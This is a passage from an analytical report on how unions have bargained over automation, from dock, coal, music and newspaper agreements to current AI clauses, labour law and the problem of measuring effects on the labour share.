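The loss of members can also affect people who never worked near a robot. Agnolin and colleagues cite Balcázar, who found that US congressional districts with more robots had lower union membership and representatives who were less responsive to unions' interests. They also cite Kristal, who found that computers lowered the US labour share partly by weakening unions. If Kristal is right, studies that hold union strength constant underestimate how much technology has reduced the labour share.

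### Does AI change employers' incentives?

An employer can usually rent AI by the month or pay per use, so it sinks little money into the software itself. Workers therefore can't gain much by refusing to work with it after the employer has signed up, and fear of hold-up is less likely to discourage an employer from adopting AI than from building a factory. An employer that spends heavily on adapting AI to its own records, and still needs its staff to make the system work, would be more exposed.

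An employer may still have reason to replace people to protect money it has already spent elsewhere in the business. A half-finished film is worth little until the actors complete it, so a strike during production puts everything the studio has spent at risk. Digital replicas that could finish the film would remove much of that risk, but SAG-AFTRA's contract restricts their use during strikes. A translation agency has much less money tied up in unfinished work, so it would adopt AI mainly to save on wages.

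Dismissal law could also affect AI differently from robots. Traverso et al. and Belloc et al. both discuss a model by Fornino and Manera in which people keep their jobs partly because they are more flexible than robots. When demand falls, a firm can let a temporary worker go, but it still owns the robot. With AI, the firm can cancel the subscription. AI may therefore be more flexible than staff who are legally hard to dismiss, so strict dismissal rules could encourage its use even if they discouraged the use of robots.

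The findings about rents probably apply more directly to AI, because the incentive to automate depends only on whether a worker costs more than the software. They also affect the case for restricting AI. Keeping a worker costs the economy little or nothing if AI is cheaper only because the job pays a rent, but if the pay reflects a rare skill that other employers need, keeping the worker in that job wastes the skill. A general ban on replacing workers would treat both cases the same.

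Young workers may be as exposed to AI as they were to robots. American companies that adopted AI have already cut their hiring of people in their early twenties, and a ban on layoffs would not prevent that. To protect entry-level jobs, a union would need a rule on staffing or recruitment, which would also protect people who aren't yet members.

AI might not reduce union density in the way robots did. Robots spread first in car plants and other heavily unionised workplaces, while much of the writing, coding and customer service that AI can do takes place in offices with few union members. If AI eliminated 60 of the 700 service jobs in the earlier example and those workers left the workforce, the region's union density would rise from 22% to almost 23%. In film, education and health care, however, AI could replace work that union members do.

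## What happened when unions bargained over earlier machines?

Unions that bargained over earlier machines often won higher pay or secure jobs for their members, but in most cases the work shrank. Dockworkers and musicians won payments that still exist, while New York's newspaper printers won jobs for life, but few people followed them into the trade. None of these cases shows what would have happened without an agreement, and only the West Coast docks have detailed enough figures to compare pay with output over many years.

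### West Coast docks

In the 1950s, work rules on the Pacific coast kept many dockworkers busy. A crane load built by hand could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds, a gang usually had eight men in the ship's hold, and some goods that arrived on pallets had to be unpacked and stacked again. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, saw that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and in 1957 it decided to let employers buy out the rules.

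ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960) let employers bring in labour-saving machines, change working methods and cut the minimum number of men in the hold to four, as long as they didn't overload individual workers. In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for early retirement, death benefits and a minimum weekly income if the new methods left too little work. Only men already fully registered qualified, and the income guarantee didn't cover work lost to a recession.

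The expected shortage of work didn't come at first. Hours worked rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966 because trade grew faster than productivity, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). The union never needed the income guarantee, and in 1966 eligible men each received $1,223 of the unspent money. One estimate that Keesling cites put employers' net gain at $120 million, about four times the size of the fund.

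Keesling's figures also show whether pay kept up with output. If hourly labour costs and tons handled per hour rise at the same rate, the labour cost per ton stays the same.

| Period | Labour cost per hour | Tons per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1967 | +55% | +57% | −2% |
| 1967–1971 | +10% | +67% | −34% |
| 1971–1977 | +121% | +113% | +4% |

Almost all of the fall in labour cost per ton came in the four years after 1967, as shipping moved to containers. Just before this, in 1966, the union had signed a five-year contract with the largest wage rise in the industry's history. The rise was 90 cents an hour, far too little to match a two-thirds rise in output per hour. The union also gave up the income guarantee. Much of the new fund, now $6.9 million a year, was used to encourage older men to leave by paying $13,000 to those who retired at 62 or over after 25 years'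 service.

Dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 and regained some of what they had lost. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, financed by a charge of $1 a ton on container cargo that non-members handled near the ports. Hourly labour costs then rose slightly faster than output per hour until 1977. The guarantee has lasted. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) describes a weekly income for eligible registered workers who can't get full-time work, including those who lose work to technology.

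By 1977 the ports handled almost three times as much cargo as in 1960 with half as many hours of work. After adjusting for consumer prices, which had roughly doubled, an hour of labour cost employers over 80% more, but their total labour bill was about 7% lower. Capital & Main argues that dockworkers' pay, unlike that of most Americans, rose with their productivity. That is true of most of this period but not of the years when containers took over.

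Labour's share of revenue on the docks probably fell too, though Keesling gives no figures for what employers charged. If their charges per ton had risen with consumer prices, labour's share would have fallen by about two thirds. The actual fall was probably smaller, because containers made shipping cheaper and competition led employers to pass some of the saving on to customers. Tons per hour also overstates the gain in productivity, because it leaves out the hours of inland warehouse workers, who now packed many of the containers.

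### Coal

The United Mine Workers made a harsher bargain in March 1950. Coal was losing customers to oil, and the union's president, John L. Lewis, believed that only mechanised mines could pay better wages. *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024) describes the understanding behind the contract, which was that the union would not resist machines and miners would receive a share of the proceeds. Lewis expected that fewer miners would work for higher wages, and that small mines that couldn't afford the machines would close.

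The settlement ended a strike of about a month. It raised pay by 70 cents a day and the employers' payment to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*. By 1954 employers were paying 40 cents a ton.

Unlike a pay rise, a payment per ton doesn't give mine owners more reason to replace miners with machines. Suppose two mines each produce 1,000 tons a day, one with 200 miners and the other with 100. At 30 cents a ton, both owe the fund $300 a day. If the union instead collected $1.50 a day for each miner, the first mine would owe $300 and the second only $150, so the owners of the first would have another reason to mechanise. But a payment per ton makes coal more expensive compared with oil, and the fund loses income when sales fall.

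Employment in soft-coal mines fell by more than half during the 1950s. Machines were one cause, and another was that railways and households were switching to other fuels. According to *Productivity Changes in U.S. Coal Mining* (1997), output per worker grew by slightly over 4% a year for 45 years. At that rate, an industry with constant output needs about a third fewer hours of work after ten years. The same study found that inputs other than labour grew steadily in relative importance, which suggests that labour's share of costs fell. The agreement can't account for all of this, because production also moved to new regions and to surface mines.

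The fund kept its income as long as coal was mined, however few people mined it, so it was a good way to support retired miners, but it couldn't replace lost jobs. It also had to collect from reluctant employers. In a case before Watkins, a federal judge, its trustees sued a contractor for 40 cents a ton on coal mined between 1954 and 1959.

### Recorded music

By 1942, bars and radio stations could play a record instead of hiring a band. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* reports that James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, said recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of his members. From 1 August that year, union musicians refused to make commercial records, though they could still play live on the radio.

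The union held out for 27 months, despite orders from the War Labor Board and pleas from President Roosevelt. The last of the major companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, settled in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay into a fund for every record they sold, but the union didn't ask them to make fewer records. The fees started at a quarter of a cent, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944), while Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians* gives 1.5 to 2 cents, perhaps because the fee varied between records. At 2 cents, a record that sold a million copies brought in $20,000.

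More than 600 record labels signed similar contracts, according to DeFrancesco, and the fund paid musicians across the United States and Canada to give free public concerts. Musicians who lost work to records therefore received part of the income from them. Few AI agreements give workers who lose work to AI a similar share.

This arrangement caused resentment within the union. The players who made the records received none of the royalties directly. Most of the money went to tens of thousands of small-town musicians who earned their living in other jobs, according to *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), published by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM. Many big-city musicians believed that Petrillo used the fund to buy votes at union conventions.

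The original fund turned out to be illegal, and the union struck again for most of 1948 to replace it. The replacement, the Music Performance Trust Fund, still exists. Its own history (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022) also traces the musicians' pension fund and their residuals from recordings and films to these two strikes. The strikes therefore gave musicians a lasting claim on income from recordings, although they did not bring back the regular jobs that bands had lost.

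### Newspaper printers

New York's newspaper printers were once strong enough to keep machines out. In the 1960s the New York Post tried to install a computer to speed up typesetting. The printers' union demanded half the savings on wages, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer, as Time's *Unions* reported. In 1970 the printers won a 42% pay rise over three years at the New York Times, just as the paper's profits began to fall, according to *The Old 'Gray Lady' Gets a Face-Lifting*.

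The New York newspaper printers' bargaining position collapsed once newspapers could be published without them. When they struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper could already print two million copies a day without them. That July, their union let the Times and the Daily News automate typesetting. In return, 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, received job security, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, though Time's *The Press* predicted that it would radically shrink their branch.

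The Times set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978. The guarantee protected only the printers on the list, so when one left, the publishers could save money by not filling the post. If 5% had left each year, the number of printers at the Times would have fallen from 810 to about 460 by the end of the contract without any layoffs.

This was a managed exit, an agreement that treats current members well while their occupation disappears. For a printer in his fifties, it may have been the best outcome available. It probably helped maintain labour's share of the newspapers' income at first, because the printers kept their wages after machines took over much of their work. But the agreement included no payment tied to circulation or advertising, so the publishers could keep the later savings.

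The press operators reached a similar compromise after a long strike in 1978. The principles they agreed with the Times and the Daily News included guarantees for "regular" press operators and the publishers' right to reduce the workforce, according to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978).

### The East and Gulf Coast docks since 2024

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts are trying to restrict automation instead of selling the right to it. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024, then returned to work while talks on technology continued. In February 2025, its members ratified a six-year contract with nearly 99% of the vote. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

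The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), accepted two bans until September 2030. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, ports can't use fully automated terminals or equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", or operate the cranes that unload ships by remote control. For other technology that affects jobs, an employer must notify the union before buying it and negotiate over staffing. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, which could take seven months or more, so the union can delay most technology but can't veto it.

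Enforcement is stronger than in most AI agreements. The union can request an independent audit of any new technology that has gone through this process. An operator found to have broken the rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold labour.

The most contested machines are semi-automated cranes that stack containers on land. They do part of each movement without an operator, so one person can supervise several by video. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported, before the text was public, that employers had promised one extra job for each such crane, even where the cranes were already in use. The contract promises less, because it leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged. Each new crane needs its own operator while the cranes serve ships and trucks at the same time, but when they serve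 only ships, the local union and employer negotiate the number of operators.

The top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63, and employers also pay royalties on containers. An arbitrator set the first royalty in 1960, at up to $1 a ton on containers that outsiders had packed, with lower rates for ships that carried fewer containers. The royalties now total $5.60 a ton, so a container with ten tons of cargo packed elsewhere brings in $56 for cash payments, health care and other benefits. Under the previous contract, employers kept half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. Ending this could bring each worker at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars a year, according to Labor Notes.

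It is too early to tell how the contract will affect employment or the labour share. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, so automation will continue in some form. The bans also expire with the contract in 2030, and employers who expect to be free of them then can prepare in the meantime.

### Why some gains lasted

The agreements differed in four ways that help explain what became of them.

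| Agreement | Could employers manage without the union's members? | Coverage | Payment tied to output | Protection for later workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks | No | The whole coast | From 1972, on some containers | Yes, once registered |
| Coal | No, but customers could buy oil | Most large companies | Yes, per ton | Little, as jobs disappeared |
| Recorded music | Not for new records | More than 600 labels | Yes, per record | Yes, through a permanent fund |
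| New York printers | Yes, by 1974 | Newspapers in one city | No | No |
| East and Gulf Coast docks | No | Maine to Texas | Yes, per ton | Yes, but on lower starting pay |

Control of a bottleneck seems to have mattered most. Ships have to be unloaded somewhere and ports can't move abroad, so West Coast dockworkers could still stop trade with a strike after containers had cut the hours of work, and recover part of what they had lost. Printers couldn't do the same, because the machines had removed both their work and their ability to stop production. Actors could face the same problem if they renegotiate the "Tilly tax" only after studios have learned to make films with synthetic performers.

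Even ports face competition on some routes. In 2015 the ILA and USMX cut the combined royalty on Caribbean cargo at Florida and Gulf ports from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton, because the full charge made it harder for carriers that used union labour to compete. Coast-wide union coverage protects a royalty only where customers have no cheaper way to ship.

A payment tied to output gives workers part of the gain without another strike, but only if its value keeps up with prices. The container royalty of 1960 is still $1 a ton. Consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since then, so that dollar buys less than a tenth of what it did. The union made up for this partly by adding royalties and partly through growth in trade. A percentage of revenue would have kept pace with prices automatically.

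How long an agreement can matter depends on whom it covers. The West Coast fund of 1960 covered only men registered at the time, and if the union had negotiated nothing more, its agreement would have ended much as the printers' did. The later pay guarantee covers registered workers in general, including people who joined decades afterwards. It supports their income but does not set their number, so employers can still register fewer people.

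### Insiders, outsiders and costs

Critics argue that these agreements reward people who already have jobs at the expense of everyone else. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Carlsson and Stallone (1996) criticise the 1960 dock agreement from the left, as a surrender to faster work that also divided dockworkers into ranks. The East Coast contract has a milder version of this division. New dockworkers started at 60% of the top rate in the contract's first year and will start at 48% in its last, although anyone who works enough hours reaches the top rate after four years.

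High union pay can also harm people who never get such jobs, by leaving them with less productive work elsewhere. In the 1960s, the union for reporters at New York's newspapers feared a more direct harm, that more papers would close and journalists would lose their jobs too if the printers kept blocking automation.

Port employers make a similar case about trade. In USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), they argue that most East and Gulf Coast ports have no room to expand, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking containers more densely with modern equipment. They say this would also bring more jobs and higher wages. During the talks, USMX (2024) complained that the union wanted to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades.

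The ILA replies that it supports technology that makes ports safer and more efficient, as long as a person remains in control. It says that semi-automation replaces jobs too. It points to a New Jersey terminal where trucks now make nearly 10,000 trips through the gates on a busy day, up from 1,500 in the past. This example shows that a port can grow a great deal with union labour, but it doesn't show whether automation would have made it grow faster or more cheaply.

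The West Coast ports are better evidence for the unions on costs. Labour cost per ton was a third lower in 1977 than in 1960, even before adjusting for inflation, although the dockworkers had won large pay rises and an income guarantee. According to Air Freight News, the union complained in 1963 that employers were increasing workloads instead of buying machines, and it demanded forklifts. But the union had agreed to accept machines, so this is weak evidence about the cost of keeping them out. The Post's abandoned computer is a closer example of that.

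Unions that try to help outsiders may meet opposition from their own members. The New York players disliked the musicians' fund because it spread its money far beyond the people who made records. Members could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that used payments from a studio or hospital to support people the employer had never hired, since the members' bargaining power had won the money.

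## How many workers can AI agreements reach, and have they worked so far?

AI agreements can cover at most about one American employee in nine, because the rest have no union contract. Unions have used these agreements to shut down particular AI tools, but most clauses deal with notice, training or surveillance, and few affect how much workers earn. Hollywood has the most detailed terms, but a general fall in production makes it hard to tell whether they have affected jobs and pay.

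### Union coverage and AI clauses

Unions represented 11.2% of American employees in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Only 5.9% of private sector employees were members, compared with 32.9% in the public sector. Membership was especially low in some of the office industries where AI can do much of the work: 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. It was 4.7% among workers aged 16 to 24, and companies that adopt AI have cut hiring of people in their early twenties.

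Coverage varies much more in Europe. Collective agreements cover 98% of employees in France, 92.1% in Spain and 72.1% in the Netherlands, but only 49% in Germany and 20.4% in Hungary, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*. The OECD finds that coverage is high and stable only where unions negotiate with several employers at once, usually for a whole industry.

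Few of these agreements mention AI. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that only 20% of unions surveyed in European service industries had an agreement that addressed it. The figure comes from Kahancová's *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management in European Services* (2024). Of 90 responses, 69% reported no such agreement and 11% were "don't know". The survey dates from 2023. It counts unions, not workers, so a union with one small AI agreement counts as much as one that bargains for a whole industry.

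Kahancová also summarises about 30 agreements. Three quarters dealt with training, and 62% with involving workers or unions when employers introduce new technology. Only three covered surveillance. Using chatbots instead of people was among the subjects that interested the unions least, though that may have changed since 2023.

French employers must publish their company agreements. For *L'IA dans les entreprises*, Greenan, Napolitano and Pillosio (2024) searched 285,421 agreements published between 2017 and April 2024 for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". They found 242 that mentioned AI, fewer than one in a thousand, although the proportion grew two and a half times between 2018 and 2023. Large firms signed many of the 242, so the proportion of workers covered is probably higher than the proportion of agreements.

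An agreement may mention AI without protecting workers. In the information and communication industry, nearly a quarter of the paragraphs mentioning AI only described the company's business. Eurofound notes that Ireland's public service agreement for 2024 to 2026 commits the unions to cooperate with the introduction of AI. By contrast, 24 French agreements on remote work guarantee that employers won't use AI to monitor people at home. IRES's *Dialogue social, Accords collectifs et Intelligence artificielle* (2025), from a French research institute that works with trade unions, describes innovative AI agreements as still very marginal.

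Clauses on surveillance seem to be more common in the United States. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one rule on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers. If they were right about their contracts, such rules cover about 4% of all American employees. Between 40% and 50% of members didn't know what their contract contained. Even if all of their contracts had such a rule, the total covered would be less than a tenth of employees.

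### How work moves beyond an agreement

Even a strong clause has little effect on the national labour share if few employers sign it. Suppose firms that produce 10% of national value added sign agreements that keep their labour share at 60% when it would otherwise have fallen to 55%. The national share is then half a percentage point higher than it would be without the agreements. By comparison, the labour share in US nonfarm business fell by about 0.9 of a percentage point in the past year.

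Some work may also move to firms without an agreement. The table continues the example, assuming these firms are highly automated and have a labour share of only 40%.

| Share of covered output that moves | Effect of the agreements on the national labour share |
|---|---|
| None | +0.5 points |
| A fifth | +0.1 points |
| A quarter | None |
| Three tenths | −0.1 points |

New companies are one gap in the coverage of AI agreements, because they start without a union. After American workers form a union, it takes an average of 463 days to ratify a first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). A start-up could build its whole business around AI in that time.

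Established employers can give work to contractors. The Canadian Union of Public Employees therefore advises its branches to use bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing members' work to AI, Canadian HR Reporter notes. In Denmark, a 2024 agreement between the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F classifies all of the platform's cleaners as employees, which brings them under collective bargaining. It also makes Hilfr responsible for its algorithms' decisions, which cleaners can challenge through Denmark's labour dispute system.

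Work delivered electronically, such as translation or visual effects, can also move abroad quickly. An American contract doesn't normally bind a foreign supplier. AI could encourage such moves by lowering language barriers, or discourage them by doing the work more cheaply than people in either country.

Customers may also switch to AI products from other companies. Managers at the news company Politico told staff in late 2025 that new AI products were changing how people find news and that large technology companies were competing for Politico's audience. If readers get their news summaries from a chatbot, a rule that keeps AI out of Politico's newsroom won't protect the journalists' jobs. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has also licensed its content to OpenAI since 2023, so it can earn money from AI that newsroom staff never use.

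An employer can shrink the workforce covered by an agreement without moving any work elsewhere. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the University of Toronto planned to save $20 million in a year by not replacing staff who left. More than 6,100 employees prepared to strike before the two sides settled. Their new contract adds job protections and a letter of intent on AI, but it does not bar the university from replacing people with AI. The letter recognises a need for human judgement in employment decisions and for monitoring AI's impact on administrative work.

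### Must employers bargain over technology?

American law requires an employer with a union to negotiate over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. It doesn't require an agreement, and after a genuine deadlock the employer can usually impose its final offer. Two Supreme Court decisions leave it unclear how far the duty to negotiate extends to automation.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to save money. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained first, because the contractor's employees did the same work in the same plant and the company had invested no new capital. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the people who worked there. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as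 severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The judges explicitly left automation for later cases.

A publisher that replaces its translators with an AI subscription looks more like the company in *Fibreboard*, because its business stays the same, it invests little and its main aim is to save on labour. If it stops selling translations altogether, it looks more like the cleaning company. Many uses of AI fall between these cases because they change the product as well as reducing the work, so an employer could argue that it was changing the direction of its business.

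The rules also limit what an employer can do alone while a contract is in force. In December 2024, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, ruled in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* that an employer can act without bargaining only on matters where the union has clearly given up its right to bargain (OnLabor, 2024). A vague management-rights clause would therefore not be enough to let an employer introduce AI without negotiating. The ruling may not last, because the NLRB's general counsel has argued for overturning it, according to the law firm Benesch.

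A dispute over the video game Fortnite concerns the same duty. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games, for using an AI version of Darth Vader's voice. The actor James Earl Jones had agreed to this use of his voice before he died, but other union members had earned money by imitating it in games. The union said the company had replaced their work without notice or bargaining. *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes the dispute as one about process, not the technology itself. Epic still went further in April 2026, when it introduced a feature that lets Fortnite's creators add other AI characters, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over AI Darth Vader in Fortnite*.

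German employees can also elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace and is legally separate from the unions. The table compares its rights with those of an American union.

| | American union | German works council |
|---|---|---|
| Where workers can have one | Where a majority chooses a union | In any private workplace with at least five permanent employees |
| AI that can monitor staff | The employer must normally bargain, but can act after a deadlock | The employer needs the council's consent or a ruling from a conciliation committee |
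| Replacing staff with AI | A duty to bargain over the effects, and possibly over the decision | Consultation on the decision; in larger firms, the council can usually force a compensation plan |
| Pay | The union can bargain and strike | The council can't strike, and normally can't set pay that unions negotiate |

German law has referred explicitly to AI since 2021, when it became easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert on the subject. Their strongest right is a veto over employee monitoring, but in January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to block employees' use of ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts whose data their employer couldn't see.

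French staff committees have a weaker version of these rights. Employers must inform and consult them about new technology. In 2022, a court in Pontoise ruled that introducing such technology is enough to entitle a committee to an expert, whether or not jobs are at risk.

German works councils are therefore better placed than American unions to control surveillance, and often to win compensation for people who lose their jobs. Neither country's law gives workers a right to share in the savings from AI. In Germany, unions would normally negotiate such a share, and collective agreements formally cover less than half of employees. Schnabel (2025) adds in *Unions and employers' associations in Germany* that these agreements still directly or indirectly affect three in four employees, partly because other employers use them as a guide to pay.

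### The case for bargaining by industry

Two American think tanks that favour stronger unions want to change the bargaining system because of AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October 2026, argues that union density alone is sometimes not enough during technological change and that industry-wide bargaining can help. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published that November, calls for laws such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions and penalise employers who obstruct them.

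Congress is also considering the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by June 2026. As introduced, it would send deadlocked talks over a first contract to mediation and then to binding arbitration. That would help new unions get a contract sooner, but each would still bargain with a single employer.

An industry-wide agreement could cover new firms from their first day. It would also reduce the advantage of avoiding unions, because domestic rivals would follow the same rules. Industry-wide negotiators would have reason to consider the lost sales that cause excess automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

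Hollywood already has something similar because the major studios choose to negotiate together, but American law doesn't extend their contracts to producers who haven't signed. Unions can also copy terms from one employer to the next. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* recommends this based on a Pennsylvania case, but the approach still depends on each employer having a union.

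European experience suggests that broad bargaining coverage doesn't ensure that workers get AI clauses, or that those clauses are strong. In France, collective agreements cover almost all workers, mostly at industry level, yet few company agreements address AI. In Spain, industry agreements in banking and insurance include AI clauses, but Eurofound finds that such clauses mainly protect workers from indiscriminate use of algorithms and make automated decisions more transparent. Only some guarantee jobs.

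Employers often object that a single set of terms can't suit every firm. This objection is stronger against some clauses than others. A small local newspaper could give 60 days' notice of a new AI tool as easily as a national one, but might not be able to afford the same staffing rules. Large firms could also accept expensive conditions knowing that smaller rivals would struggle to meet them.

Another objection is that if every domestic firm must pay more to automate, customers may face higher prices or turn to imports. An industry agreement therefore works best where foreign competition is limited, as in hospitals or local transport. It would work less well in software or translation.

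Wexler reports that Canadian employers have resisted AI protections, saying it is too early to agree on rules because the technology is changing quickly and its effects are still unknown. That is a reason to avoid fixing detailed technical rules for years, but a contract could let either side reopen talks when the technology changes. In Luxembourg, unions proposed a national AI agreement covering all industries. According to the union OGBL, employers were reluctant and wanted to bargain company by company instead.

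Changing the law may not change bargaining coverage quickly. After Romania's 2022 reform, the government reported coverage of 28% for 2023, while Eurofound gives 42.6% for 2024. The gap could reflect a rapid recovery or a difference in method.

### Grievances and arbitration

The NewsGuild, which represents about 27,000 American journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Its dispute with Politico is one of the clearest tests of whether a union can enforce these provisions.

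Politico's union contract took effect in 2024 and covers more than 225 journalists there and at its sister publication, E&E News. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A person must also oversee the use of AI. But Politico introduced two tools without following these rules. Live Summaries posted unedited accounts of events such as the 2024 Democratic convention, and Report-Builder wrote policy reports of about 500 words for subscribers.

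The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. Ponsford (2025) reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that management said it respected the decision. After further talks, Politico agreed to shut both tools down permanently, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

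This victory shows that a duty to give notice can be worth more than it seems. A notice clause alone doesn't let a union refuse a tool, but an employer that ignores the clause may later have to give the tool up. However, the ruling took 15 months, and the convention was long over by then. An employer might therefore risk ignoring the clause for a tool that it expects to replace within a year.

Part of the ruling may also become less useful as AI improves. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Both tools had made obvious mistakes. An employer with a more accurate tool could defend the quality of the tool's output, but the employer would still have to give notice, bargain and provide human oversight.

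The effect on the labour share is unknown. The NewsGuild presents the result as a defence of journalism by humans and gives no figure for jobs or pay saved. Shutting down the tools protected future pay if they would later have replaced journalists. But if they produced reports that Politico would never have paid a journalist to write, shutting them down may have reduced its revenue without raising its payroll.

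An Ontario arbitration board ruled against the Ontario Public Service Employees Union on 17 August 2026. The board was setting the terms of a new contract rather than enforcing an existing clause. The contract covers 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, whose staff can't legally strike. The union wanted the hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the board refused because the contract's existing rules on technological change were broad enough to cover AI.

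The union did not get its new clause, but it can cite the board's reasoning about the existing one in a grievance if a hospital later introduces AI that displaces staff. It might have less success if the AI changes how people work but does not meet the contract's definition of technological change. Many older contracts have similar rules, so a search for contracts that mention AI may undercount the workers who have some protection from it.

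These cases are a poor guide to how often unions win. Unions publicise their victories, while many grievances end in private settlements. Employers may also drop a tool before anyone files a grievance, so a clause can work without leaving a public record.

### Writers' and actors' jobs since 2023

Hollywood's AI clauses took effect as the industry was shrinking. The Writers Guild of America West counted about 1,800 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The guild's 148-day strike stopped work for part of that period, and streaming companies were already ordering fewer series.

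The contraction also affected the writers' health plan. Screen Daily reports that in recent years more writers relied on extended coverage, which keeps them insured through periods with little work. Partly as a result, costs for care from the plan's regular providers had risen by 13% a year since 2019. The $280 million in new health funding that the guild won in 2026 therefore partly makes up for a shortage of work.

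None of this means that the AI clauses failed. If the number of series fell by 30% but the clauses kept employment 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, 73.5 of every 100 jobs would remain instead of 70. Someone looking only at the total would see a loss of more than a quarter and might conclude that the clauses had done nothing or even driven work away.

There is also no good comparison group. The major studios accepted the same terms at about the same time, so researchers can't compare one that signed with one that didn't. Productions outside the contract tend to have smaller budgets. Foreign productions would be a misleading comparison if American studios moved work abroad to avoid union costs, because the move would raise employment abroad while lowering it in the United States.

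The 2023 contracts covered much more than AI. They raised minimum pay, and the writers' contract introduced a streaming bonus and staffing rules. Any of these changes could have affected employment and earnings. The strikes also moved work from one year to another, which makes 2023 look unusually weak and the following recovery unusually strong.

Average earnings could mislead as well. Suppose three writers earn $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000. If the first loses her job, average earnings among those still working increase from $100,000 to $125,000, although neither has had a pay rise and total pay has fallen by $50,000. An AI clause that protected established writers while studios hired fewer beginners would look successful if judged by average earnings.

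It may also be too early to see much effect. During the 2026 negotiations, studios still described their use of synthetic performers as hypothetical. If so, the rules on them could hardly have saved many jobs by then. Digital replicas could provide better evidence if the studios or SAG-AFTRA published how many actors refused consent, how many production days the replicas saved and how much actors were paid for the replicas.

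### Measuring the effect on the labour share

The existing surveys and counts do not measure whether AI agreements raise the labour share. Equitable Growth asked union members what they believed their contracts contained, and Greenan and colleagues counted and analysed passages in agreements. Neither study compares payroll with value added before and after an agreement.

A better study would follow employers with and without AI clauses for several years. It would need each employer's payroll, value added, use of AI and exact agreement terms. It would also need each employer's spending on freelancers and software, to distinguish outsourcing from automation.

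Employers that accept AI clauses may be more profitable than those that refuse, or face stronger unions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the clauses. Contract dates could partly solve this problem. Some newsroom contracts expired soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while others had years to run. If the parties set those dates for unrelated reasons, researchers could compare newsrooms that negotiated AI terms early with similar ones that had to wait.

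Such a study would need many employers, because a single firm's labour share changes for all sorts of reasons. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ here is the standard deviation of changes in the labour share and δ is the effect that researchers hope to detect. If σ is five percentage points and δ is two, they need about 100 employers with a clause and 100 without. The NewsGuild's 85 to 90 contracts are almost enough for the first group, but many publishers don't release accounts for each newsroom.

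Researchers may do better to start with France, where published agreements give the employer's name and the date of signature, so they could be matched to company accounts. By April 2024, 160 organisations had signed agreements that mentioned AI, but many of the agreements only described the business or discussed the future. Researchers would first have to identify the ones that required an employer to do something differently.

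## Would a claim on profits, a levy or a tax protect workers better?

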